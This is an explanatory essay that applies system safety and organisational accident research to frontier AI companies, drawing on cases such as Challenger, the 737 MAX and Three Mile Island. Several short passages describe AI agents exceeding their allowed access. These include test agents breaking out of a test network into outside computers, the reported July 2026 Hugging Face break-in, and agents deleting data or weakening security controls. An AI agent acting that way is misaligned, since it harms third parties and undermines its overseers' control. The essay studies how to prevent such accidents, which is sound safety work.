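# System safety and safety culture in the organisations that build advanced AI

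## What is system safety, and why apply it to AI companies?

System safety is a branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents by analysing and controlling a whole system: the technology, the people who build and operate it, their organisation and the rules they work under. Engineers first developed it for missiles and spacecraft, and its lessons later spread to fields such as civil aviation and healthcare. Since about 2020, several researchers have argued that artificial intelligence needs it too. The question matters most at frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a serious mistake at one of them could harm people far beyond the company.

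### Loss, accident, hazard and risk

The people responsible for a system begin by deciding which outcomes, called losses, they will not accept. An accident is an unintended event that results in a loss. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT whose work shaped the modern field, counts lost missions, money and information as losses, along with deaths and injuries. This broad definition suits AI companies because their accidents may first damage data and computers.

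Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions in its surroundings are bad enough. The US military defines it more loosely, as any real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap (quoted in *System Safety*, an entry in SEBoK, an online handbook for systems engineers). *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains that Leveson's narrower definition limits the list of hazards to states the system should never be in, which gives designers something they can remove. Risk combines how severe a loss would be with how likely it is.

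An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task over many steps instead of only writing answers. Suppose a company wants to test how good its newest agent is at breaking into computers, and counts a break-in to anyone else's computers as a loss. The hazard is the state in which the agent is running and has an open route from the test network to the internet. That state may last for weeks without harm. If the agent then finds a weak server outside the test network and gets in, the company has had an accident, because the people in charge did not intend the break-in, regardless of what the agent was trying to do. If the agent tries and fails, the company has had a near miss. The risk is the damage such a break-in would do, combined with the chance of it happening during the test. The company cannot repair every weak server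 on the internet, but it can close the route, which is why safety engineers spend most of their effort on hazards.

### Reliable parts, unsafe system

In engineering, reliability is the probability that something meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. A system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe, though many people assume otherwise. Leveson's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that stopped communicating when it arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999.

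Mars Polar Lander had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs. When a leg touched the ground, the software was to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds so that the craft did not tip over. But the legs unfolded much earlier, at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt tended to produce a brief false signal. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, completed in March 2000 by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the programme for NASA, reconstructs what happened next. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. Most of the false signals in tests lasted long enough for that. The software stored the result and never cleared it. At 40 metres it checked for faulty sensors, but the false signal had ended by then and the sensors passed. The software then acted on the stored touchdown and shut down the engines.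 The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. The planned speed was 2.4, according to the board's chairman, Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

On Leveson's account, nothing failed. The noise from the legs was normal and expected, and the software engineers had heard from others that such a signal would mean a landing. The record supports her, with the qualification that a system-level requirement did forbid any use of the sensor data until just before landing. Engineers left that sentence out when they turned the system requirements into a specification for the software. The software therefore met the specification its programmers worked from but broke the system-level requirement, which is why Casani could tell Congress that it "was not properly implemented". No one knows for certain that the lander crashed this way, because it sent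 no data during the descent and the board could not rule out other causes. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, calls the cause unknown and this scenario the most likely. Even so, better legs, sensors or computers would not have removed the flaw that the board found.

The board also worked out how people had missed the flaw. On 16 June 1997 a test of the legs showed the false signal. Two weeks later engineers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 a test with the flight software running might have exposed the problem, but a wiring error blocked the sensor signals. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the leg test. No one noticed the flaw until an engineer testing the next lander pressed a button too early and saw the engines cut out.

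A system can also be unreliable but safe. Leveson mentions systems that engineers design to fail into a harmless state, and operators who prevent an accident by ignoring the official procedure. Similarly, an AI agent that kept stopping to ask for permission would be unreliable but, in many settings, safer than one that didn't.

Comparing an AI model against a specification is unreliable. Leveson points out that a failure exists only relative to some requirement, and nobody has written a complete set of requirements for a general-purpose model. Companies instead rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test tasks. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common performance score), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that good results on such tests, including tests for "safety" or "alignment", are properties of a component. They consider good results necessary, but not proof that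 the system around the model is safe.

### From missile silos to software

*An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) describes how the builders of the Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s made nobody responsible for the safety of the whole system. Each engineer was responsible for the reliability of his own part, and problems where parts connected went unnoticed. Within eighteen months of the 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos. The air force had typically blamed accidents on pilots, but these missiles had none. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to design, operations and management. The Minuteman missile then became the first weapon with a formal system safety programme written into its contracts. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA hired Jerome Lederer to head safety, and he modelled its safety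 programme largely on the military's.

In 1968 Lederer wrote that system safety had to go beyond engineering and consider the attitudes of designers, the interest of top management, the effect of the law on accident investigations and even public sentiment. Software pushed the field further in this direction because it made older engineering remedies less effective. A spare valve helps because valves wear out at random, but a second copy of a program repeats the first copy's mistakes. On the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main guidance computer and its backup both shut down, as designed, when they encountered the same unexpected number. Leveson studied that loss alongside four other spacecraft accidents and found similar organisational faults behind all five, including complacency about software and responsibility spread so thinly that no one understood the whole. In three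 of the five, work continued despite signs that the software was flawed.

### Where an accident could start at an AI company

Work on a new model passes through four broad stages, which overlap in practice. The first is training, an automated process that adjusts the very large set of numbers making up the model, at first so that it predicts text well and later so that it earns a high score, or reward, on chosen tasks. An error in the reward changes what the model learns. *Organizational Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), part of a longer overview of catastrophic AI risks, describes a case at OpenAI in which researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while tidying up code. The model began to produce hate-filled and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it overnight. The damage stayed in the laboratory, but damage from a similar error might spread further today,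 because companies also train agents by letting them practise with working tools, and an agent with a network connection can affect other people's computers.

In testing, staff and outside evaluators often try to elicit a model's most harmful behaviour, for instance by measuring whether it can break into computers, sometimes with its usual refusals switched off. Preventing harm then depends heavily on the barriers around the test. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A product can also kill someone before it goes on sale. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was still testing struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators named the distracted test driver's conduct as the probable cause. As Dobbe recounts, they also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing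 factors, and attributed these to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in daily work.

Employees of AI companies usually start using a new model before the public can. They have agents write software and run experiments, and some of that work involves the code and machines that will produce the next model. An agent with too many permissions could delete data or weaken a security control, and a flaw it introduces into training code could affect every model trained with that code. Outsiders have little chance of noticing such problems because the model has no customers yet.

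At release, the company offers the model to customers through an app or a paid connection to its servers, or to everyone as a file to download. A fault that a few hundred employees could work around may now reach millions of people. The company can withdraw a model that it hosts itself but cannot recall copies that others hold, which is why Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside count a leak or an unintended release among the accidents to fear. A company that checks for safety only at release leaves the three earlier stages unchecked. Leveson also gives a reason to start early, which is that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the first phases of a project. Her figure describes conventional engineering and may not apply to AI, where developers can discover a model's abilities after training it.

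### How the discipline reached AI

AI researchers first used the word "accident" in a narrower sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine-learning system, for instance when its designers specify the wrong objective. It set out five technical problems for researchers to study by experiment. The definition fits the flipped reward sign well but the Uber crash poorly, because much of what went wrong at Uber was in how the company supervised its drivers.

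Raji and Dobbe (2024) applied this vocabulary to real accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper that other researchers were already citing in 2020. They found that it covered a range of the problems but left out much of how safety measures fail or succeed in use. One of their cases was software that predicts crime. Engineers can correct for bias in the predictions, but if officers keep making more arrests in the same over-policed neighbourhoods, those arrest records become the data for the next model.

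Dobbe's 2022 chapter explicitly applied system safety to AI, pairing each of seven lessons from Leveson's book with an AI case. Some of the lessons restate the point about reliability. Others are that operator error is a product of the operator's environment, that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, and that blame hinders learning. The methods he recommended include Leveson's STPA, in which analysts look for hazards by asking how each control decision in a system could be unsafe. His most serious example was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring system.

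Most of his cases were systems already in public use, which differ greatly from a frontier company's training runs. He did discuss large language models, which he called unsafe by design because their developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on something so flexible. He also warned that it would be naive to expect the methods to transfer without difficulty. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) later applied the same perspective to the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the risks of advanced AI.

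Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside came to the same literature out of concern about catastrophes as large as human extinction, which Kroll and colleagues regard as a distraction from harms in existing systems. Yet both groups tell AI companies to examine their own incentives and whether bad news reaches senior managers. Because the groups otherwise disagree so much, their agreement is some evidence that this advice is sound, but the evidence is weaker because they draw on many of the same disasters.

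*Organizational Risks* argues that an accident can come from how an organisation is run, even if nobody means harm and no competitor is pressing it. Its evidence includes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at Chernobyl, both in 1986, and the escape of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979, which killed at least 66 people. None of the three organisations had a commercial rival, but not all of them were free of pressure. The same paper reports that NASA had let the pace of launches override safety before Challenger, and Leveson cites an official finding that cost and schedule goals led people to cut corners on the Mars Polar Lander. These cases suggest that an organisation can generate dangerous pressure by itself.

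Frontier AI companies compete hard, so nobody can observe the effects of organisational causes there separately from the effects of competition. If those causes create danger even without competition, ending the race between companies would remove only part of the danger, and a company could reduce the rest without waiting for its rivals.

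## Why do competent organisations miss warnings of disaster?

After a disaster, investigators often find that people in the organisation had known about the danger, sometimes for years. Carelessness does not account well for these failures at NASA or Boeing, which employed skilled engineers and had detailed safety procedures. Since the 1970s researchers have developed better explanations, and two recent papers apply them to the companies that build AI.

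### Warnings that nobody puts together

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied 84 official reports on accidents in Britain and published his conclusions in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that large accidents almost never happened by chance. He wrote that in most cases "some forewarning is available potentially, and some avoiding action is possible notionally" (quoted in *The Failure of Foresight*, 2022). Turner used the term "failure of foresight" for cases where an organisation did not use such forewarning.

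He divides a disaster into six stages. At first, the organisation holds beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions that fit them. During the incubation period that follows, which often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs pile up without anyone noticing or understanding them. A trigger, which may be trivial in itself, then exposes the gap in the precautions. Harm follows at once, people improvise a rescue, and the organisation finally revises its beliefs and rules. The organisation has to prevent the disaster during the incubation period, when the warnings are hardest to recognise.

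*Barry Turner*, a scholarly review of Turner's work, lists his reasons why organisations miss warnings of disaster. People hold rigid beliefs about what is dangerous, or a smaller problem distracts them from a bigger one. They dismiss complaints from outsiders and are reluctant to fear the worst. Information gets lost in complicated situations, and some safety rules are so out of date that nobody notices when they are broken.

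Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, examined three disasters in detail, including the collapse of a heap of colliery waste onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in October 1966, which killed 144 people, most of them schoolchildren. A heap at Aberfan had already slid in 1944, and an engineer had written a sensible memorandum on how such heaps slide, which lay forgotten in a drawer until 1965. In all three cases, the people in charge had neglected complaints from outside and played down the danger as it grew.

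Turner observed that organisations coordinate their work partly by getting decision-makers to neglect the same considerations, so a well-run organisation may be very consistent in what it overlooks. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, whom Ansell quotes in *Disaster Incubation*, draws from Turner five ways a warning can fail: nobody has the information, nobody appreciates its significance, nobody combines it with what others know, nobody passes it up to senior managers, or it fits none of the organisation's categories. An AI company might have this last problem if an agent behaved strangely without causing a software fault or a security breach, because no team would then be responsible for investigating.

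### Warnings that people learn to accept

Engineers at NASA had seen the warning and written it down, but the space shuttle Challenger flew anyway. The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to explain why in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm because nothing bad has happened yet.

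The process begins when equipment behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers study the anomaly, decide that the risk is tolerable and go ahead. When nothing bad happens, they take this as evidence that they were right. The next anomaly then seems acceptable if it resembles the last one, and people stop comparing it with the original standard. Each step is small and follows the proper procedure.

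Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters against hot gas. The designers had not expected the gas to damage the rings, but engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and after several later ones. They recorded it openly. Yet, as Barkett, Graham and colleagues recount in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), people at NASA took each safe landing as confirmation that the shuttle was safe to fly. A safe landing proved only that the gas had not burned all the way through on that flight.

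The space shuttle Challenger was due to launch on the morning of 28 January 1986, when temperatures were forecast to be below freezing. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its boosters, argued in an emergency teleconference against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's managers disputed the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

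NASA had once required proof that a flight was safe, and under that rule the lack of any experience below 53°F would have been a reason to wait. But the launch schedule had slipped several times, and by January 1986 the people who wanted to delay had to prove that the flight was unsafe. The lack of experience now counted against them, because they had no data to show that the seals would fail. Kroll and colleagues conclude from Challenger that permission to dissent is not enough when dissenters have no power over the decision.

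Vaughan argued that the managers and engineers who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. She rejected the view that NASA's managers were "amoral calculators" who knowingly risked lives. If she is right, more rules would have done little, because the people involved were already following the rules.

### Small savings that add up

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought that an organisation could move towards an accident without anyone dismissing a warning. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as movement within a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the company goes bankrupt, beyond another the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third there are accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from overload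 by looking for easier methods. Both pressures tend to move work towards the accident edge, as people try small changes and keep those that save money or effort. Safety campaigns push in the opposite direction, but people cannot see the accident edge and have to rely on their own idea of where it is.

Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew had each made decisions that saved money or time. Excess load and passengers made the ship less stable, while time pressure and a different kind of berth changed how the crew docked. By then a single act could set off the disaster, but no department could see how its choices combined with the others' choices.

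The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed this idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). He argued that an organisation under lasting competitive pressure makes many small adjustments, each of which makes the next easier to justify. According to Ansell, Dekker found Turner too "Newtonian", meaning too interested in the broken part that triggers an accident. The criticism seems unfair, since Turner wrote that the nature of the last error before a disaster was relatively unimportant. The idea of drift has a more serious weakness, because almost any accident can look like the end of a drift if nobody knows where the accident edge is until someone crosses it.

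The three explanations call for different remedies. If warnings are scattered, the company needs better ways to collect them. If people have learned to accept a danger, more reporting will not help much, because they have already read the reports. If each department is trimming the safety margin a little, the company needs someone to watch the total, even if every department is honest and well informed.

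### When the regulator drifts too

An independent regulator is supposed to notice warnings that a company misses. The Boeing 737 MAX is the standard example of how that protection can fail. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data, and the pilots could not override it in time.

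When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing decided to compete by modifying the existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines costly simulator training. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. At first MCAS was a minor system for rare situations in which the nose pointed steeply upwards. Boeing later gave it more authority and made it rely on a single sensor. Barkett and colleagues note that each change was assessed and found acceptable.

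The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the FAA had come to rely on trust instead of independent checks. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers who raised concerns. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing presented the system's good record on a military tanker as enough evidence that it was safe, although the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

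The theory of normalisation fits Boeing less well than NASA. Barkett and colleagues themselves write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks, and Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure caused the company to suppress safety activities. This is closer to the knowing trade-off that Vaughan ruled out at NASA. The difference matters in practice because the threat of fines may influence a company that weighs safety against profit, but people who believe they are safe see no reason to change.

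### Four mechanisms at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, and argue that all four now operate at frontier AI companies. They support this claim much better for some mechanisms than for others.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. AI companies compete hard, but Barkett and colleagues also claim that the burden of proof has shifted inside these companies, as it did at NASA. To support this, they cite a mathematical model of an AI race, a 2014 book on superintelligence, a paper on the rhetoric of racing and a proposal for cooperation between companies. These are arguments about what competition might do, and none is a record of how a company decided to release a model.

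False assurance from past success is the belief that a system must be safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. Barkett and colleagues say that when a model passes its tests and its release goes smoothly, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests are good. They point to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which is strong evidence that the barriers around OpenAI's test were inadequate. The break-in is evidence of false assurance only if staff had trusted those barriers because earlier tests had gone well.

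Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for the way division of labour and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it. As evidence of this, Barkett and colleagues cite first-hand accounts from former OpenAI employees. Jan Leike, who led work there on keeping very capable AI under control, resigned in 2024 and said the company put "shiny products" before safety. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders also left and criticised the company publicly. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. Their complaint also suggests that leaders heard the concerns and gave them too little weight, whereas under structural secrecy the concerns would never have reached them.

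The evidence is strongest for weak oversight. According to Barkett and colleagues, AI companies define their own safety policies, carry out the evaluations and enforce the results, and outsiders can check much of this by reading the policies. They call the mechanism "erosion", a term that fits the FAA better than AI, because the FAA had independence to lose, while no US regulator has ever had to certify a frontier model before release. Barkett and colleagues also expect outsiders to fall further behind each year, because the expertise needed to judge frontier models comes from building them.

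Barkett and colleagues consider AI companies more exposed than NASA or Boeing, which had mature procedures and, in Boeing's case, five decades of experience with the 737. But the theory of normalisation of deviance is hard to apply to such a young industry, because a practice can only deviate from a standard and AI has few settled standards. They answer that whatever the industry does becomes the baseline, so practices that would count as deviant in an older field are normal in AI from the start. If so, AI companies may resemble Turner's organisations, which begin with mistaken beliefs, more than they resemble NASA, which had a standard and gradually departed from it.

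### Six lessons from other industries

Kroll and colleagues draw on a wider range of disasters and list six lessons that they think the AI industry has not learned.

| Lesson | Earlier case | Counterpart in AI | Main support for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety | A study of a healthcare model that underestimated Black patients' needs |
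| Incentives override safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto | Studies in which AI practitioners described their workplaces |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Rapid product cycles and talk of an "AI race" | General accounts of the technology industry |
| Staff hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms | Testimony by a former Meta employee about Instagram |
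| Safe components can form an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and guard models | Analogy with other complex software |
| Designers leave the hard decisions to operators | Air France flight 447 | A "human in the loop" gets the blame for mistakes | The fatal Uber crash of 2018 |

Silicon Valley Bank is an unusually clear case of an organisation changing the test that gave it a warning. A stress test by its risk department showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and the department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank collapsed. A frontier AI company would do something similar if it loosened a safety test because its models kept failing, although a failed test can also mean that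 the test is bad.

Much of this evidence concerns real AI systems, but little of it comes from the training or testing of frontier models. The Meta testimony, for instance, was about the effects of Instagram's recommendations on teenage girls. The studies of practitioners come closest, because participants reported that their employers' structures and incentives hindered their work. Those studies date from 2019 to 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. They show that the obstacles exist but do not measure how often these obstacles lead to harm.

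### The trouble with studying only disasters

Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, pointed out in 1994 that investigators study only systems that failed and ignore similar ones that did not. Suppose a hundred organisations work under heavy production pressure and three have a disaster. Someone who studies those three will find production pressure every time and may conclude that it is very dangerous, even though the other 97 worked under it without a disaster. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This makes it more likely that the process is widespread, but disasters are rare in those industries, so its presence alone is not enough to predict one.

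Barkett and colleagues accept the point. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and organisations that have not failed rarely open their records in the same way. They say the cases show how the mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure".

Hindsight can also distort inquiries into disasters. Turner warned that inquiries tend to address the problem as the disaster later revealed it, rather than the much less clear one that people faced at the time. Rasmussen noted that workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, so after any accident an investigator can easily find someone who broke a rule, even though the same person would also have broken it on days when nothing happened.

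Hindsight makes the warning before the Challenger launch seem clearer than it was at the time. On the night before the launch, the engineers' evidence about cold looked weak, because hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Among the flights with damaged seals, there was no obvious link to temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights without damage. All four flights with seal temperatures of 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The engineers could have done this analysis, but they made a version of the mistake that Perrow described and looked only at the cases where something had gone wrong.

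The same uncertainty applies to AI companies today. Barkett and colleagues concede that resignations and revised safety policies are consistent both with normalisation and with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They also admit that engineers could measure an O-ring's erosion, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is an anomaly at all. They think this makes the danger greater, because people cannot correct problems they cannot see. AI companies also discuss these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did before their accidents. Barkett and colleagues doubt that this awareness helps while the incentives stay the same, but acknowledge that their claim is hard to verify.

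They do propose a test that does not require waiting for a disaster. AI companies publish successive versions of their safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety and should strengthen or clarify the limits it sets on dangerous capabilities. If it is normalising deviance, its revisions should follow competitive events and become more permissive. Researchers could compare the date of each change with both kinds of event. Turner also suggested comparing disasters with near misses. At AI companies, that comparison would depend on how fully they record near misses and whether they let outsiders see the records.

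## Are serious accidents inevitable in complex systems?

Turner and Vaughan studied disasters that somebody could, at least in principle, have prevented by acting on a warning. Charles Perrow argued, by contrast, that certain systems will sooner or later have a serious accident however carefully people run them. He called these "normal accidents" because the structure of the system causes them, though they may be rare. Researchers in California replied by pointing to organisations that had run dangerous systems for years with remarkably few accidents. If Perrow's argument applies to AI, good management would not be enough to make the most dangerous systems safe, and companies would have to redesign them or do without them.

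### Complexity and coupling

Nothing that people design, build or operate is perfect, so engineers add backups and alarms, which handle most failures. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his theory, is about cases where two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way that no designer expected. Two properties of a system determine how likely such a combination is and how badly it ends.

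Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot understand at the time. Its signs include feedback loops, parts that serve several functions, controls that influence each other, and instruments that give only indirect information. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a breakdown near the end.

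Tight coupling is a lack of slack. The steps of a process must happen in a fixed order and without delay, there is only one way to reach the goal, and substitutes exist only where the designers provided them. A failure can therefore spread before anyone understands what is happening.

A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so people understand its failure even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take over a class and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators face failures they do not understand and have little time to respond.

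Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling calls for central control, because only people at the top of the organisation can see the whole system. But the people closest to the equipment also need to make decisions, because they can make sense of the small, unexpected failures that arise in complex systems. He thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to be both centralised and decentralised.

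### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. His early article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes the accident in detail. The trouble probably began with a faulty valve in the equipment that purified the plant's water. Someone had also forgotten to reopen two other valves after a routine test. A relief valve on the reactor then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.

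A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve was closed. The plant had installed this light after the same valve failed earlier, but it showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not the valve's real position. Emergency pumps began injecting water into the reactor. The operators saw low pressure in the core and high, rising pressure in the pressuriser, a connected vessel that controls the pressure of the cooling water. No instrument showed the water level in the core. The operators feared that the pressuriser would fill completely, which could cause serious damage, so they cut the emergency flow to about half. This worsened the loss of cooling, and more than half of the core melted.

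Perrow counted four failures that combined to cause the accident. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. The plant was also very tightly coupled. Its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in some rival designs.

His claim that nobody could have prevented the accident is harder to accept. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the emergency flow. They found the fault in time, partly because the reactor was running at only nine percent of capacity. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, urged the company to alert other plants, but it did so only after Three Mile Island.

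Perrow replies that the Davis-Besse report stood out only in hindsight, because utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year. Some of the manufacturer's experts had feared that leaving the pumps on would cause the damage the operators were trying to avoid. The new instructions the company finally issued proved dangerous at another plant within months. This is a good argument that better communication would not have been enough, but it does not show that the accident was inevitable, because the operators would have known where the water was going if a light had shown the valve's real position. Barkett and colleagues add that the operators had become used to dealing with anomalies informally, so practice at the plant had moved far from the written procedures.

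### Safeguards that add danger

The misleading light was itself a safety improvement. Perrow thought the problem was general, because every safeguard is another part that can fail, mislead people or interact with the rest of the system. The supervisor at Three Mile Island released radioactive gas partly because he did not trust the reactor's backup cooling system, fearing it might leak. So many alarms went off that the operators had to silence some. The publisher's summary of Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* gives Chernobyl as another example, because tests of a new safety system there helped cause the meltdown.

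Perrow wrote that backups and good training help to prevent accidents. But he argued that the number of possible combinations of failures grows faster than anyone's ability to plan for them, and that safety features add to this growth.

The theory also covers fewer accidents than is often assumed. Perrow says that most accidents come from the failure of a single component and are preventable. He classes the best-known disasters of the 1980s as avoidable rather than as normal accidents: Challenger, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people. He also observed that accidents rarely become catastrophes. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but each time the other conditions, such as a large population nearby and the wrong wind, were missing. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside conclude from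 Perrow's work that AI companies should try to stop accidents from growing into catastrophes, as well as trying to prevent them.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. These organisations, which they called high-reliability organisations, run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer accidents than expected. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe flights at sea as the most extreme of the operations they studied.

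An aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Rochlin and colleagues write that this work is so complicated that nobody on or off the ship can know every task involved. They expected the crew to follow orders strictly down a steep hierarchy, and were surprised by how flexible it was in daily work. In 1991, La Porte and Paula Consolini described similar flexibility in air traffic control. The formal ranks applied in quiet periods, but when traffic was heavy, controllers relied on whoever had the relevant skill. Both cases are relevant to Perrow's dilemma because the same organisation could be centralised at one moment and decentralised at the next.

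The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this work into five habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). The same five habits now appear in advice to other industries, such as the Academy of Management's *Want to improve hospitals*.

| Habit | What it means | A practice that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | People treat a small fault as a sign of a larger one | Sailors walk the length of the flight deck looking for loose objects that could wreck an engine |
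| Reluctance to simplify | People do not settle for the first convenient explanation | Crew members with different jobs check the same landing independently |
| Sensitivity to operations | People keep an up-to-date picture of the work | During landings the crew talk constantly over several channels and listen for anything unusual |
| Commitment to resilience | People prepare to recover from errors they did not foresee | Air traffic controllers gather round a colleague with heavy traffic to help spot conflicts |
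| Deference to expertise | The person who knows most decides, whatever their rank | The lowest-ranking sailor on deck can suspend flights on seeing a danger |

Naval flying has become safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites US Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These figures cover all naval aircraft and are not adjusted for fleet size, and the navy also improved its ships and aircraft over the same period, so we cannot tell from them how much of the gain came from the crews' habits.

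The research also has the reverse of the weakness that Perrow found in studies of disasters. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, and these alone can't show whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the field, points out that the original studies covered units within larger organisations, such as flight operations on a carrier, and that these units may not have been typical of the whole. It also describes a gun drill with one step that nobody could explain until a veteran recognised it as holding the horses. Some practices that researchers saw in reliable organisations may have been equally unnecessary.

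### A test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories by applying both to accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces. These forces should have suited the reliability theory, because they had military discipline, generous budgets and an obvious reason to put safety first. Perrow reports that Sagan found the reliability theory inadequate.

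He gave two further reasons to expect accidents. People in a complicated organisation cannot pay attention to everything, so they may match solutions to problems almost by chance. The many units of the nuclear forces also have their own interests, which, according to Perrow, made training ineffective and often kept the units from learning from accidents.

Sagan's work also supports Perrow's suspicion of safeguards. In the 1960s, American bombers carrying nuclear weapons circled above the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the base lost contact, the crews could report whether it was still there. In January 1968 one of the bombers crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the base, commanders might have mistaken the silence for a Soviet attack, which was the kind of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent.

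Sagan's evidence is strong against the claim that good organisations learn reliably from their mistakes. It is weaker evidence that a catastrophe was inevitable, since none of the incidents led to an accidental nuclear explosion or a war. Perrow can attribute this to luck and the Berkeley group to the safeguards, but a history without a catastrophe cannot settle which is right. Perrow also cites a more direct test, a 1999 study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling at chemical plants and supported his theory.

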